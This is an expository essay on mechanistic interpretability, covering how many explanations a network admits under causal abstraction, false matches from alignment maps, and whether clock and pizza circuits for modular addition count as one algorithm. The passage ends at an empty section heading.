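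### Counting explanations in a tiny network

A perfect score might also fail to single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". To explain the network, one has to identify which gates it uses and which units hold their values.

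Interpretability researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches:

- Starting with circuits, they tested every possible subset of the units and links to see whether it computed XOR perfectly on its own, and 85 did. They then looked for logic gates that fitted each unit's activations, given the gates that fed it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.
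- Starting with algorithms, they took two candidates and searched for units that gave an IIA of 100 per cent. They found 159 perfect alignments, and both algorithms had some.

Some of the explanations in these counts do not conflict. The researchers excluded interpretations that only swapped the labels 0 and 1, but they treated the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. Both locations can be correct, because a network can compute a value in one layer and pass it on to the next. The more serious result is that two different algorithms each scored 100 per cent on one network. This is more likely with XOR than with most tasks because XOR has only four inputs, ignoring the added noise, and so only 16 pairs of base and source.

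Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. One plausible reason is that a network computing more gates has fewer spare units in which an accidental match can occur.

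Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since that would mean rejecting an entirely different algorithm just because it used one more unit. They suggest stricter criteria, such as that an explanation should account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving out any part of it.

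### Matching any network to any algorithm

In those searches, each variable had to correspond to particular units. DAS also allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows more than that. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
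- No layer loses information, so different inputs always leave different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The right adder shows why the second assumption matters. If its middle layer holds only a and b + c, the layer has lost information about b, and no map can find S there. But if the layer also keeps a copy of b that nothing later uses, its state identifies the whole input. An unrestricted map can then in effect read off both inputs, compute 9 + 3 = 12, and choose a state from which the network will output 12. The network passes the test even though the map has done the addition. A similar trick lets a device that records its inputs implement almost any automaton.

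The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps made from reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, as if the two comparisons were no longer there. The flexible maps scored close to 100 per cent in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network makes its comparisons would therefore depend on the kind of map she allowed. But an algorithm that begins by copying the first object scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, and further experiments suggested that the flexible maps were too small to match it.

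The most striking results came from Pythia, a family of language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in the opposite order. The algorithm uses this variable to choose a name.

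Only the larger models that Sutter and colleagues tested learned this task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The IIA reached 100 per cent with randomly initialised models, whose weights still have their random starting values. The theorem does not cover these models, because they can't do the task, so this finding is experimental. An untrained model has not learned any way of choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied one. Researchers can therefore use an untrained copy of the network as a control. If a type of map can find the algorithm in the untrained copy, finding it in the trained network is not evidence that training put it there.

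### Why restrict the map?

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions. One reason is that each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it can use a linearly stored value directly. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar rule of thumb in neuroscience, where researchers assume that other parts of the brain can easily use information if a linear function can extract it.

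The experiments on Pythia somewhat support this restriction. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored almost 100 per cent throughout training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did, which began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. The researchers found this suggestive but had no formal argument for why it should favour linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

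However, networks can also store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model with a proven non-linear causal variable, but they describe small recurrent networks that have them. These networks learn to repeat a sequence of symbols, and they store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. A researcher who allows only linear maps would miss such variables. If she allows more complex maps, she has to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and there is no agreed way to do so. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had already faced the same problem with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never resolved it there.

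In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) justify one restriction without relying on how networks happen to store information. They assume that each concept already has its own block of numbers, and prove that two kinds of change preserve every abstraction built on those blocks: recoding a block's contents in any reversible way, linear or not, and moving the numbers to new positions. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction.

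Their example has two binary variables, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. The same information can be expressed with Y<sub>1</sub>, which is 1 when X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> differ and 0 otherwise, and Y<sub>2</sub>, which equals X<sub>2</sub>. In the new variables, "set X<sub>1</sub> to 0" becomes "copy the current value of Y<sub>2</sub> into Y<sub>1</sub>", so an instruction that gave one variable a fixed value now depends on another variable.

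This result gives a precise meaning to the idea of a notational variant. Storing a running total as five times its value on the clock face recodes values within a block and changes only the labels. Mixing blocks can change what it means to intervene on a variable. The theorem takes the blocks as given, however, and does not determine which blocks a trained network has. A rotation found by DAS usually mixes many units, so using it means making a claim about where the network stores its variables, which needs evidence.

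One algorithm for hierarchical equality checks whether the items in each of two pairs are the same, then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit in which one part records whether the first pair is the same and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part records whether the second pair is the same, although this can be worked out from the other two parts. With a suitable map, the circuit implements the algorithm. But to set the algorithm's variable for the first pair, an experimenter has to give one part of the circuit a new value and another part a new rule. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they doubt that the algorithm explains how the circuit works.

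### False matches with simple maps

Even a rotation can find an algorithm that the network does not use. Suppose the right adder's middle layer holds four numbers: a, b + c, 2b and c. The network outputs the sum of the first two, and the other two are idle copies. Now take the direction that gives these numbers the weights 3, 1, 1 and −1. On every input,

3a + (b + c) + 2b − c = 3(a + b)

so this direction tracks S exactly. On the base (1, 2, 3) the layer holds 1, 5, 4 and 3, and the weighted total is 9. On the source (4, 5, 7) the total is 27. To raise the total from 9 to 27 along this direction, the swap adds 1.5 times each weight, which leaves 5.5, 6.5, 5.5 and 1.5. The network adds the first two and outputs 12, as the left-adding algorithm predicts.

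The same calculation works for every base and source, so the IIA is 100 per cent even though the network never adds a to b before including c. The swap computes the change in S from the idle copies, then applies that change to the numbers the network uses. If the researcher sets the idle copies to zero, the network still gets every normal sum right, but no map can find S.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that something similar happens in trained language models. A parasite feature joins two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates inputs by some property and one that steers the output. They prove that linear maps can produce such features if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

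Their first demonstration uses a deliberately absurd grammar rule, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The language model they used, Pythia-1b, can apply the ordinary rules and would not be expected to follow this one. They still found a map under which changing the subject's gender changed the verb's number. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates.

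The second case is more worrying, because a researcher might propose the algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and an earlier benchmark had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying a one. If it does, then replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64, which has a carry, with its value from 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations did not find such a variable, but searching with the slightly more flexible map did.

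Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with about 99.1 per cent when they removed two random dimensions, so its answers hardly seem to depend on the supposed carry. They point out that this is not conclusive, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. A plot of the two dimensions gave further evidence against the carry, because the inputs were separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the two directions of separation largely lined up.

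Ablation would not catch every false match. If the researcher removes the direction with weights 3, 1, 1 and −1 from the right adder, the output drops from a + b + c to c, as she would expect if the network relied on S. She has to ablate the idle copies separately to discover that she was wrong.

### Generalising to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the system will do in new cases, because nobody studies a system only to describe the inputs they have already tried. Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, and the proposed explanation is that she compares each pair and then compares the results. She should then also be able to do the task with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she can but still fails the task, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

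This requirement excludes some of the flexible maps. When the 2025 experiments trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low, so the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable. Geiger and colleagues also report that Huang and co-authors used linear maps to predict how models would behave on new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

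Testing whether a map generalises therefore guards well against memorisation, but not against every false match. The direction found in the right adder works for all digits, including untested ones. The mismatch appears only when the researcher changes the network itself, for instance by deleting the idle copies. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how a system will change with further training. The two accounts of the adder could make different predictions about this too, since training might alter the idle copies without affecting the sums.

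### Accepting several explanations

Some researchers do not think an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They mention a defence of DAS against the charge that it creates illusions, on the grounds that its results still allow prediction and control. They also compare having several explanations to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make the same predictions.

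This is reasonable when the explanations agree about every intervention, as they do when one merely recodes a block. The two accounts of the right adder disagree about some interventions, so at most one of them describes how it adds. They seemed equally good only because the researcher had tried one kind of swap. Psychologists who rely on behaviour often have no further test to try, but someone studying a network can ablate other parts or change values that the first test left alone. These further tests may not leave a single explanation, and nobody can try every intervention in a large network.

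Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also regard a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient. They propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to name it. They create variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 1 means that the two networks can't be told apart by their activations, and 0 means that they always can.

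Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each algorithm into a network and made 100 variants of each network. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored only 0.01. The method compares activations by linear similarity, so it needs the same kind of justification as a linear alignment map. It can also show that two networks work alike without showing how either works.

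## Do two implementations of one function count as one theory?

When two networks give the same answer to every sum, a researcher has to decide how much else must match before one explanation covers both. The table below lists five standards of sameness, from loose to strict. For each standard, the last column gives a pair of clock-face adders that meets it. Every pair except the last fails the next, stricter standard.

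| Standard | What has to match | A pair that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | every answer | the table device and the counting device |
| Same outputs and resource use | also the time taken | the counting device and the table device with a timer |
| Same intermediate states under intervention | also the effect of changing the running total or the number of steps left | a counter that looks up the next number in a twelve-entry table, and a counter that adds one in binary |
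| Same steps | also every operation in between | two binary counters, one electronic and one made of cogs |
| Same parts | also the materials and their layout | two counters from one production line |

The order holds only if we measure time in steps. If we measure it in seconds, the cogs are slower than the electronics, even though both take the same steps.

The standards also leave the researcher to choose how much detail to compare. The two counters in the third row have the same intermediate states if she looks only at running totals, but they differ inside the operation "go up by one", where one uses a table and the other carries digits. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes defining an algorithm by its execution traces, the records of what a program does as it runs. By this definition, two programs that return a truth value unchanged can be the same algorithm even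 though their text differs, depending on what the traces record.

### Why no single standard will do

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of "algorithm" that would count two programs as the same algorithm when they work in the same way, but not when they merely compute the same function. He thought the problem was probably "pie-in-the-sky". In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no such definition exists.

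Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The textbook version divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. For 1,000 and 3, the textbook version takes two divisions and Euclid's takes 335 subtractions. A child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only Euclid's version. Yet most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm".

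Blass and colleagues show that translating both versions into a simple, low-level language doesn't settle the matter, because the choice of language decides the answer. On a Turing machine that writes each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions can become the same program. If the programmer first converts the numbers to decimal and uses long division, the two versions remain different.

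The purpose of the comparison matters too. Suppose one program computes a long string of characters and another uses it as input. You can run the first program once and store the whole string, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. Or you can store nothing and rerun the first program whenever the second needs a character, which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone programming a small device would treat these as different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare might treat the difference as an implementation detail.

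Even with one person and one purpose, small changes can add up. A clock-face adder might store the answers for second numbers up to some limit, and count on from there when the second number is larger. With a limit of 0 it is essentially the counting device, and with a limit of 11 it is the table device. Raising the limit by one adds only twelve entries, which hardly seems enough to make a new algorithm, but eleven such changes turn the counting device into the table device. Blass and colleagues give similar examples from sorting and decision trees. If "same algorithm" were an equivalence relation, and each device in the series used the same algorithm as the next, then the first and last would have to use the same algorithm too.

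This is a good argument against a universal definition, but it doesn't make every judgement of sameness arbitrary. Two implementations can clearly differ even if no sharp boundary separates same from different. For example, someone who wants to predict what happens when one table entry is smudged has good reason to distinguish the table from the counter. Still, a claim that two networks run the same algorithm is incomplete until the researcher specifies what has to match.

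### Shapiro's dilemma

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about multiple realisation, the idea that different physical systems can carry out the same function or have the same functional organisation. Many have taken it as a reason to think that psychology doesn't reduce to neuroscience. If an octopus and a person can both feel pain with very different nervous systems, a theory of pain can't simply be a theory of human neurons.

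Lawrence Shapiro challenged this reasoning in "Multiple Realizations" (2000). He argued that differences irrelevant to a thing's function don't produce a second realisation, and that relevant ones may produce a second kind of thing. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not two realisations of a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. The same is true of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, if both metals are rigid enough and the mechanism is the same. A waiter's corkscrew with one lever and a winged corkscrew with two arms do seem to be different realisations, since they remove the cork in different ways. But Shapiro asked why, if those differences are so important, we should count the two as one kind of thing. They may have little in common beyond removing corks, which all corkscrews do by definition.

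The two binary counters, one made of cogs and the other electronic, fall on the first side of this dilemma, at least if we are explaining their answers and the order of their steps. The table device and the counting device fall on the second, because their differences affect how they add. Someone who accepts Shapiro's argument may therefore say that these two devices need separate theories.

Those who defend multiple realisation answer that two systems can work differently and still obey informative laws in common. Jerry Fodor's "Special Sciences" (1974) had given the example of Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The law is supposed to hold for money of very different physical kinds, and it is not part of the definition of money. An economist can therefore have a good reason to treat coins and banknotes as one kind while a chemist treats them as two. In a later book, Shapiro and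 Thomas Polger accepted that genuine multiple realisation is possible when two sciences classify things differently in the right way, but argued that it is less common than philosophers had assumed.

A defender of a single theory of the clock-face adders needs a regularity that holds for both types and goes beyond the definition of addition. The fact that changing the order of the numbers never changes the sum isn't enough, because it follows from that definition. Researchers have since looked for such regularities in neural networks trained on this task.

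### The clock and the pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on modular addition. They found that the networks placed the numbers around circles and added the angles, a method later named the clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and reported that some used a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm.

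For example, to add 4 and 9 on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees, both algorithms place 4 at 120 degrees and 9 at 270 degrees. They store each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (−0.5, 0.87) for 4 and (0, −1) for 9.

The clock algorithm adds the angles, as the clock-hand device does. The total is 390 degrees, which is one full turn and 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. The network gets there by multiplying the stored numbers and combining the products:

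cosine of the total = (−0.5 × 0) − (0.87 × −1) = 0.87

sine of the total = (0.87 × 0) + (−0.5 × −1) = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (−0.25, −0.07). This point lies inside the circle, at 195 degrees and 0.26 from the centre. The distance is the cosine of 75 degrees, which is half the angle between the two inputs. Doubling 195 degrees gives 390, so the answer is again 1. The algorithm doubles the angle because the average points either halfway between the two inputs or in the opposite direction, and doubling gives the same result in both cases.

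A network can carry out this doubling without multiplying activations. Zhong and colleagues give a circuit that uses only sums and absolute values, based on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

If the average is (x, y), the circuit computes |x| − |y| for the new cosine and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 for the new sine. For 4 plus 9, these are 0.18 and 0.09, which give a point at about 27 degrees, close enough to 30 for the answer to be 1. A network whose units turn negative totals into zero can easily compute absolute values, because the outputs of two such units, one receiving x and the other −x, add up to |x|.

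### Opposite numbers

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of the positions of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of the positions of 2 and 8, so the network can't use that point to distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10.

Networks deal with this by using several circles with different spacings, or frequencies. On our clock face, a spacing of 60 degrees to the hour puts 1 and 7 in the same place, so their average no longer vanishes. But sums of 2 and 8 also land in the same place, so this circle doesn't distinguish them. A spacing of 150 degrees doesn't help, because 1 and 7 are still opposite each other.

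Zhong and colleagues found a way round this, which they call an accompanying pizza. It averages the inputs on the 60-degree circle, reverses the average's direction, and reads the answer off the 30-degree circle. For 1 and 7, the average points to 60 degrees and the reversed average to 240 degrees, the position of 8. This method gives the wrong direction when the two inputs are equal, so it must have less weight than the main circle.

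The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained added modulo 59. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is almost opposite at one frequency may be close together at another. In one network of the pizza type, keeping only one circle gave 32.8 per cent correct answers, keeping the first three gave 91.4 per cent, and keeping all six, including three accompanying circles, gave 100 per cent. The accompanying circles alone gave 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these form early in training to compensate for the weaknesses of the main circles and become less important later.

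### How to tell a clock from a pizza

Both algorithms give each possible answer a score and choose the highest. If w is the spacing of a circle, the scores for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the average's distance from the centre. For 4 plus 9 on the 30-degree circle, the clock gives the answer 1 a score of 1 and its neighbours, 0 and 2, a score of 0.87 each. The pizza gives the answer 1 a score of 0.26 and each neighbour 0.22. Both choose 1, but the pizza does so by a smaller margin.

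Zhong and colleagues compared two types of network. One was a standard transformer. The other had constant attention, which always takes the same share of each input, so the network in effect adds the two inputs before doing anything else. They found three differences:

- They measured how the scores respond to a small change in either input's stored position. In the constant-attention network, changing one input had nearly the same effect as changing the other, with a similarity of 99 per cent. In the standard transformer the similarity was 33 per cent. The clock's multiplication makes the two effects differ, because the effect of changing one input depends on the position of the other.
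- In the constant-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. After Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, this formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.
- When they removed all but one circle, the constant-attention network got every sum wrong at certain differences between the inputs. The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

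The last result is especially useful because it comes from changing the network. The similarity between inputs is weaker evidence, because constant attention largely guarantees it by adding the inputs together at the start.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention between constant and standard. As attention became more important, the networks changed from the pizza type to the clock type, and in wider networks this change happened at a higher level of attention. Networks in between may be hybrids that use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. These hybrids raise the same problem as the adder that is part table and part counter.

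Many networks used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, met Zhong and colleagues' strict test for storing numbers on circles. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Even if clock and pizza are one algorithm, networks may also learn others for this task.

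### Inside the doubling step

The comparison of steps was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the outputs of part of the network for every possible input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but didn't trace how its units do this. The paper describes the units as carrying out numerical integration, in which a sum of many values approximates an integral.

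*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account for a simpler network that has no attention and adds its two inputs directly. The network had 512 hidden units and was trained to add modulo 23. Each unit's input and output weights came to follow cosine waves of the same frequency. The phase, or starting angle, of the output wave was always twice that of the input wave.

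We can see why this works if each unit squares its input, which is the version that He and colleagues analyse mathematically. A unit with phase φ receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

It squares this and adds the result, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), to the score of each answer c. A single unit gives a poor score because much of its contribution depends on its own phase. But if the phases are spread evenly around the circle, those parts cancel when we average over the units, leaving

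cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the pizza formula with the distance factor squared. He and colleagues compare the process to a majority vote, since no single unit identifies the answer reliably but the whole group does. No separate part of the network computes an average and then doubles an angle. Someone who requires the same steps could therefore call this a third algorithm, while someone interested in what the group of units computes could call it the pizza algorithm.

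### One algorithm for both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets you replace one sum with several sums in smaller moduli. To add 4 and 9 modulo 12, you can add them modulo 3 and modulo 4 instead, which gives a remainder of 1 both times. On the clock face, 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave 1 when divided by 3, and 1, 5 and 9 leave 1 when divided by 4. Only 1 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

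This method doesn't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a set of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. On the 30-degree circle, the neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2. On a circle with 150 degrees to the hour, its neighbours are 6 and 8. A unit that responds to the region around 1 on the first circle narrows the answer to 0, 1 or 2, and a similar unit on the other circle narrows it to 1, 6 or 8. Again, only 1 is on both lists. The abstract algorithm is to choose a few frequencies, respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer, and combine the responses.

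McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, including the two types of transformer that Zhong and colleagues had used. They report three main findings:

- In the first layer of every type of network, the input to most units was close to a sum of two sine waves, one for each number. McCracken and colleagues could replace the units' inputs with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy over a wide range of training conditions. In later layers of transformers, they also had to include waves that depend on the sum of the two numbers.
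- The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.
- For addition modulo 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to prefer frequencies that match them.

They also prove a theorem about how many frequencies are enough. If a network chooses m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

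m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For example, with n = 59, an even chance of success and δ = 0.1, the right side is 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. With n = 590 it is 5.2, so six are enough. Making the modulus ten times larger adds only two frequencies.

This is the kind of regularity that a defender of multiple realisation needs. Frequencies aren't part of the definition of modular addition, yet one rule predicts roughly how many of them both clocks and pizzas will use. The rule doesn't extend to one-layer networks that receive each number as a separate input, without first learning where to place it on a circle. These use about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or learned positions reduces the number so much. Their theorem also assumes that scores follow the clock formula, which lacks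 the pizza's distance factor, so it covers pizza networks only approximately.

The abstract algorithm leaves many details of its implementation open. In their 2025 paper, McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can write using different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute the features in very different ways, so they don't contradict Zhong and colleagues about the circuits. They claim that a description that omits this difference still explains something.

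### Discs, circles and rings

An overlapping team made a stronger claim later that year. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two types of transformer run the same algorithm and that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument starts from the sum of two waves that each first-layer unit receives:

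cos(wa + φ<sub>1</sub>) + cos(wb + φ<sub>2</sub>)

If the two phases are equal in every unit, the units with this frequency together represent two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of a point in a disc, and that point is twice the pizza's average. If the phases are unrelated, the units represent four numbers, the cosine and sine of each input's angle. The possible values of these four numbers form a torus, which is shaped like the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither shape is the clock's circle, on which every pair of inputs with the same sum lands at the same point.

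Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both a pizza model and a clock model, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the inputs to a group of first-layer units, and the points formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most strongly. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns, the two types of transformer differed from each other by 0.02 to 0.03. Each differed by 0.17 to 0.21 from a network that usually forms a torus and receives its two inputs side by side instead of added together.

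This is good evidence that the networks called clocks are less clock-like than their name suggests, but it doesn't establish that they run the same algorithm as the ones called pizzas, for two reasons.

The difference Zhong and colleagues measured is still there. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared how the networks' scores respond to changes in each input, they found a difference of 0.78 between the two types of transformer. They label this very strong in their own table, but conclude that the two are "very close to each other under all metrics". They also found that some units in the standard transformer respond partly to the sum of the two numbers, as a clock would, and they suggest that attention acts as a weak non-linear layer. A direction that accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation may still affect the answer. A researcher could test this by removing the clock-like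 part from these units and checking whether a network with only one circle begins to fail on nearly opposite numbers.

The other reason concerns the standard of sameness. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include the network with the torus in their unified account because a disc is a linear projection of a torus. But a projection can lose information. Adding the torus's four numbers in pairs gives the disc's two, but the two don't determine the four. Another projection of the same torus keeps only the position of the first input, and a network with only this information couldn't add. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also point out that all their networks go from the torus to the same final circle. That route is addition expressed in angles, so any network that stores its inputs on circles and gives the right answers as angles will follow it. The dispute was about what the networks do along the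 way, which differs between them.

### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is a simple case of group multiplication, in which two elements combine by certain rules to produce a third. Permutations, or ways of shuffling a set of objects, are a harder case because the order of two shuffles can affect the result. According to McCracken and colleagues, Bilal Chughtai and co-authors proposed in 2023 that networks use one method for all such tasks, representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the two matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and multiplying them adds their angles, so the clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

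Dashiell Stander and co-authors (2024) examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. For example, suppose one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to second place. Together, they move the top card to second place. The combined shuffle therefore belongs to the set of all shuffles that move the top card to second place, which is a coset. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices.

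McCracken and colleagues take this to refute the claim that networks always multiply matrices. It is hard to choose between the two accounts because one can write any function of a permutation in terms of the entries of such matrices, even a function that only records which coset the permutation is in. So finding the matrices' patterns in a network's weights doesn't show that the network multiplies them. To establish that, one has to examine what the units do with the patterns.

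In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and co-authors tried to unify the two accounts in a more complete description of the same kind of network. They tested the description by turning it into a mathematical proof that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy. If an explanation leaves out an important part of how the network works, the proof can't guarantee much. They reported that the earlier explanations alone did not give a useful guarantee. This is a demanding test of whether an explanation is complete, but it doesn't require the explanation to be unique.

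McCracken and colleagues favor the coset account and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They base the conjecture on their own results for modular addition and Stander's for permutations, and acknowledge that they haven't studied the groups in between.

### Comparing whole families of implementations

Researchers have compared these networks by describing each network's algorithm and then asking whether the descriptions match. Sun and Toneva instead compare descriptions by looking at which networks implement them. They call a high-level account of a network an interpretation, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, at least approximately.

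To measure how far two interpretations are from this ideal, they use the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any network in either set to the closest network in the other. Suppose networks could be placed along a line, with the implementations of one interpretation at 1 and 2 and those of another at 1, 2 and 9. The sets share two members, but the distance between them is 7, because the network at 9 is 7 away from the closest member of the other set. A single network that fits two interpretations, like those that Méloux and colleagues found, therefore doesn't make the interpretations equivalent.

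The set of implementations depends on how abstract the interpretation is. Sun and Toneva call the greatest distance between any two implementations of an interpretation its interpretive compression. A description of every weight has only one implementation, so its compression is zero. Any network that does the sum implements "adds modulo 59", whatever method it uses. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations are evidence for equivalent interpretations, but that this evidence weakens as compression grows. An abstract algorithm that covers clocks, pizzas and networks without attention has high compression, so it is easier for a network to fit but less informative about any particular network.

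Nobody can list every implementation, so their test compares activations across a sample of variants of each network. Scores range from 0, when the two networks can always be distinguished, to 1, when they are indistinguishable. A score of 0.5 means that a network was closer to its own variant than to the other network in three-quarters of the comparisons.

Besides the hand-built networks, Sun and Toneva tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. Earlier researchers had found that the models in each family share a circuit for this task, but that the circuit differs between the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

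Sun and Toneva then compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next word or punctuation mark. The score was 0.48 over all predictions and significantly higher for closing brackets and marks that end a sentence, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. They had no independent knowledge of the algorithm here, so the result supports a hypothesis about next-word prediction but doesn't validate the test.

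Their method would probably distinguish a disc from a torus. It tests whether a linear function can convert each network's activations into the other's, and the conversion from disc to torus fails. The outcome is harder to predict for clocks and pizzas. The two types have similar first layers, so the result would depend largely on the clock-like part of the standard transformer and on whether the variants preserved it.

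### Which standard each side uses

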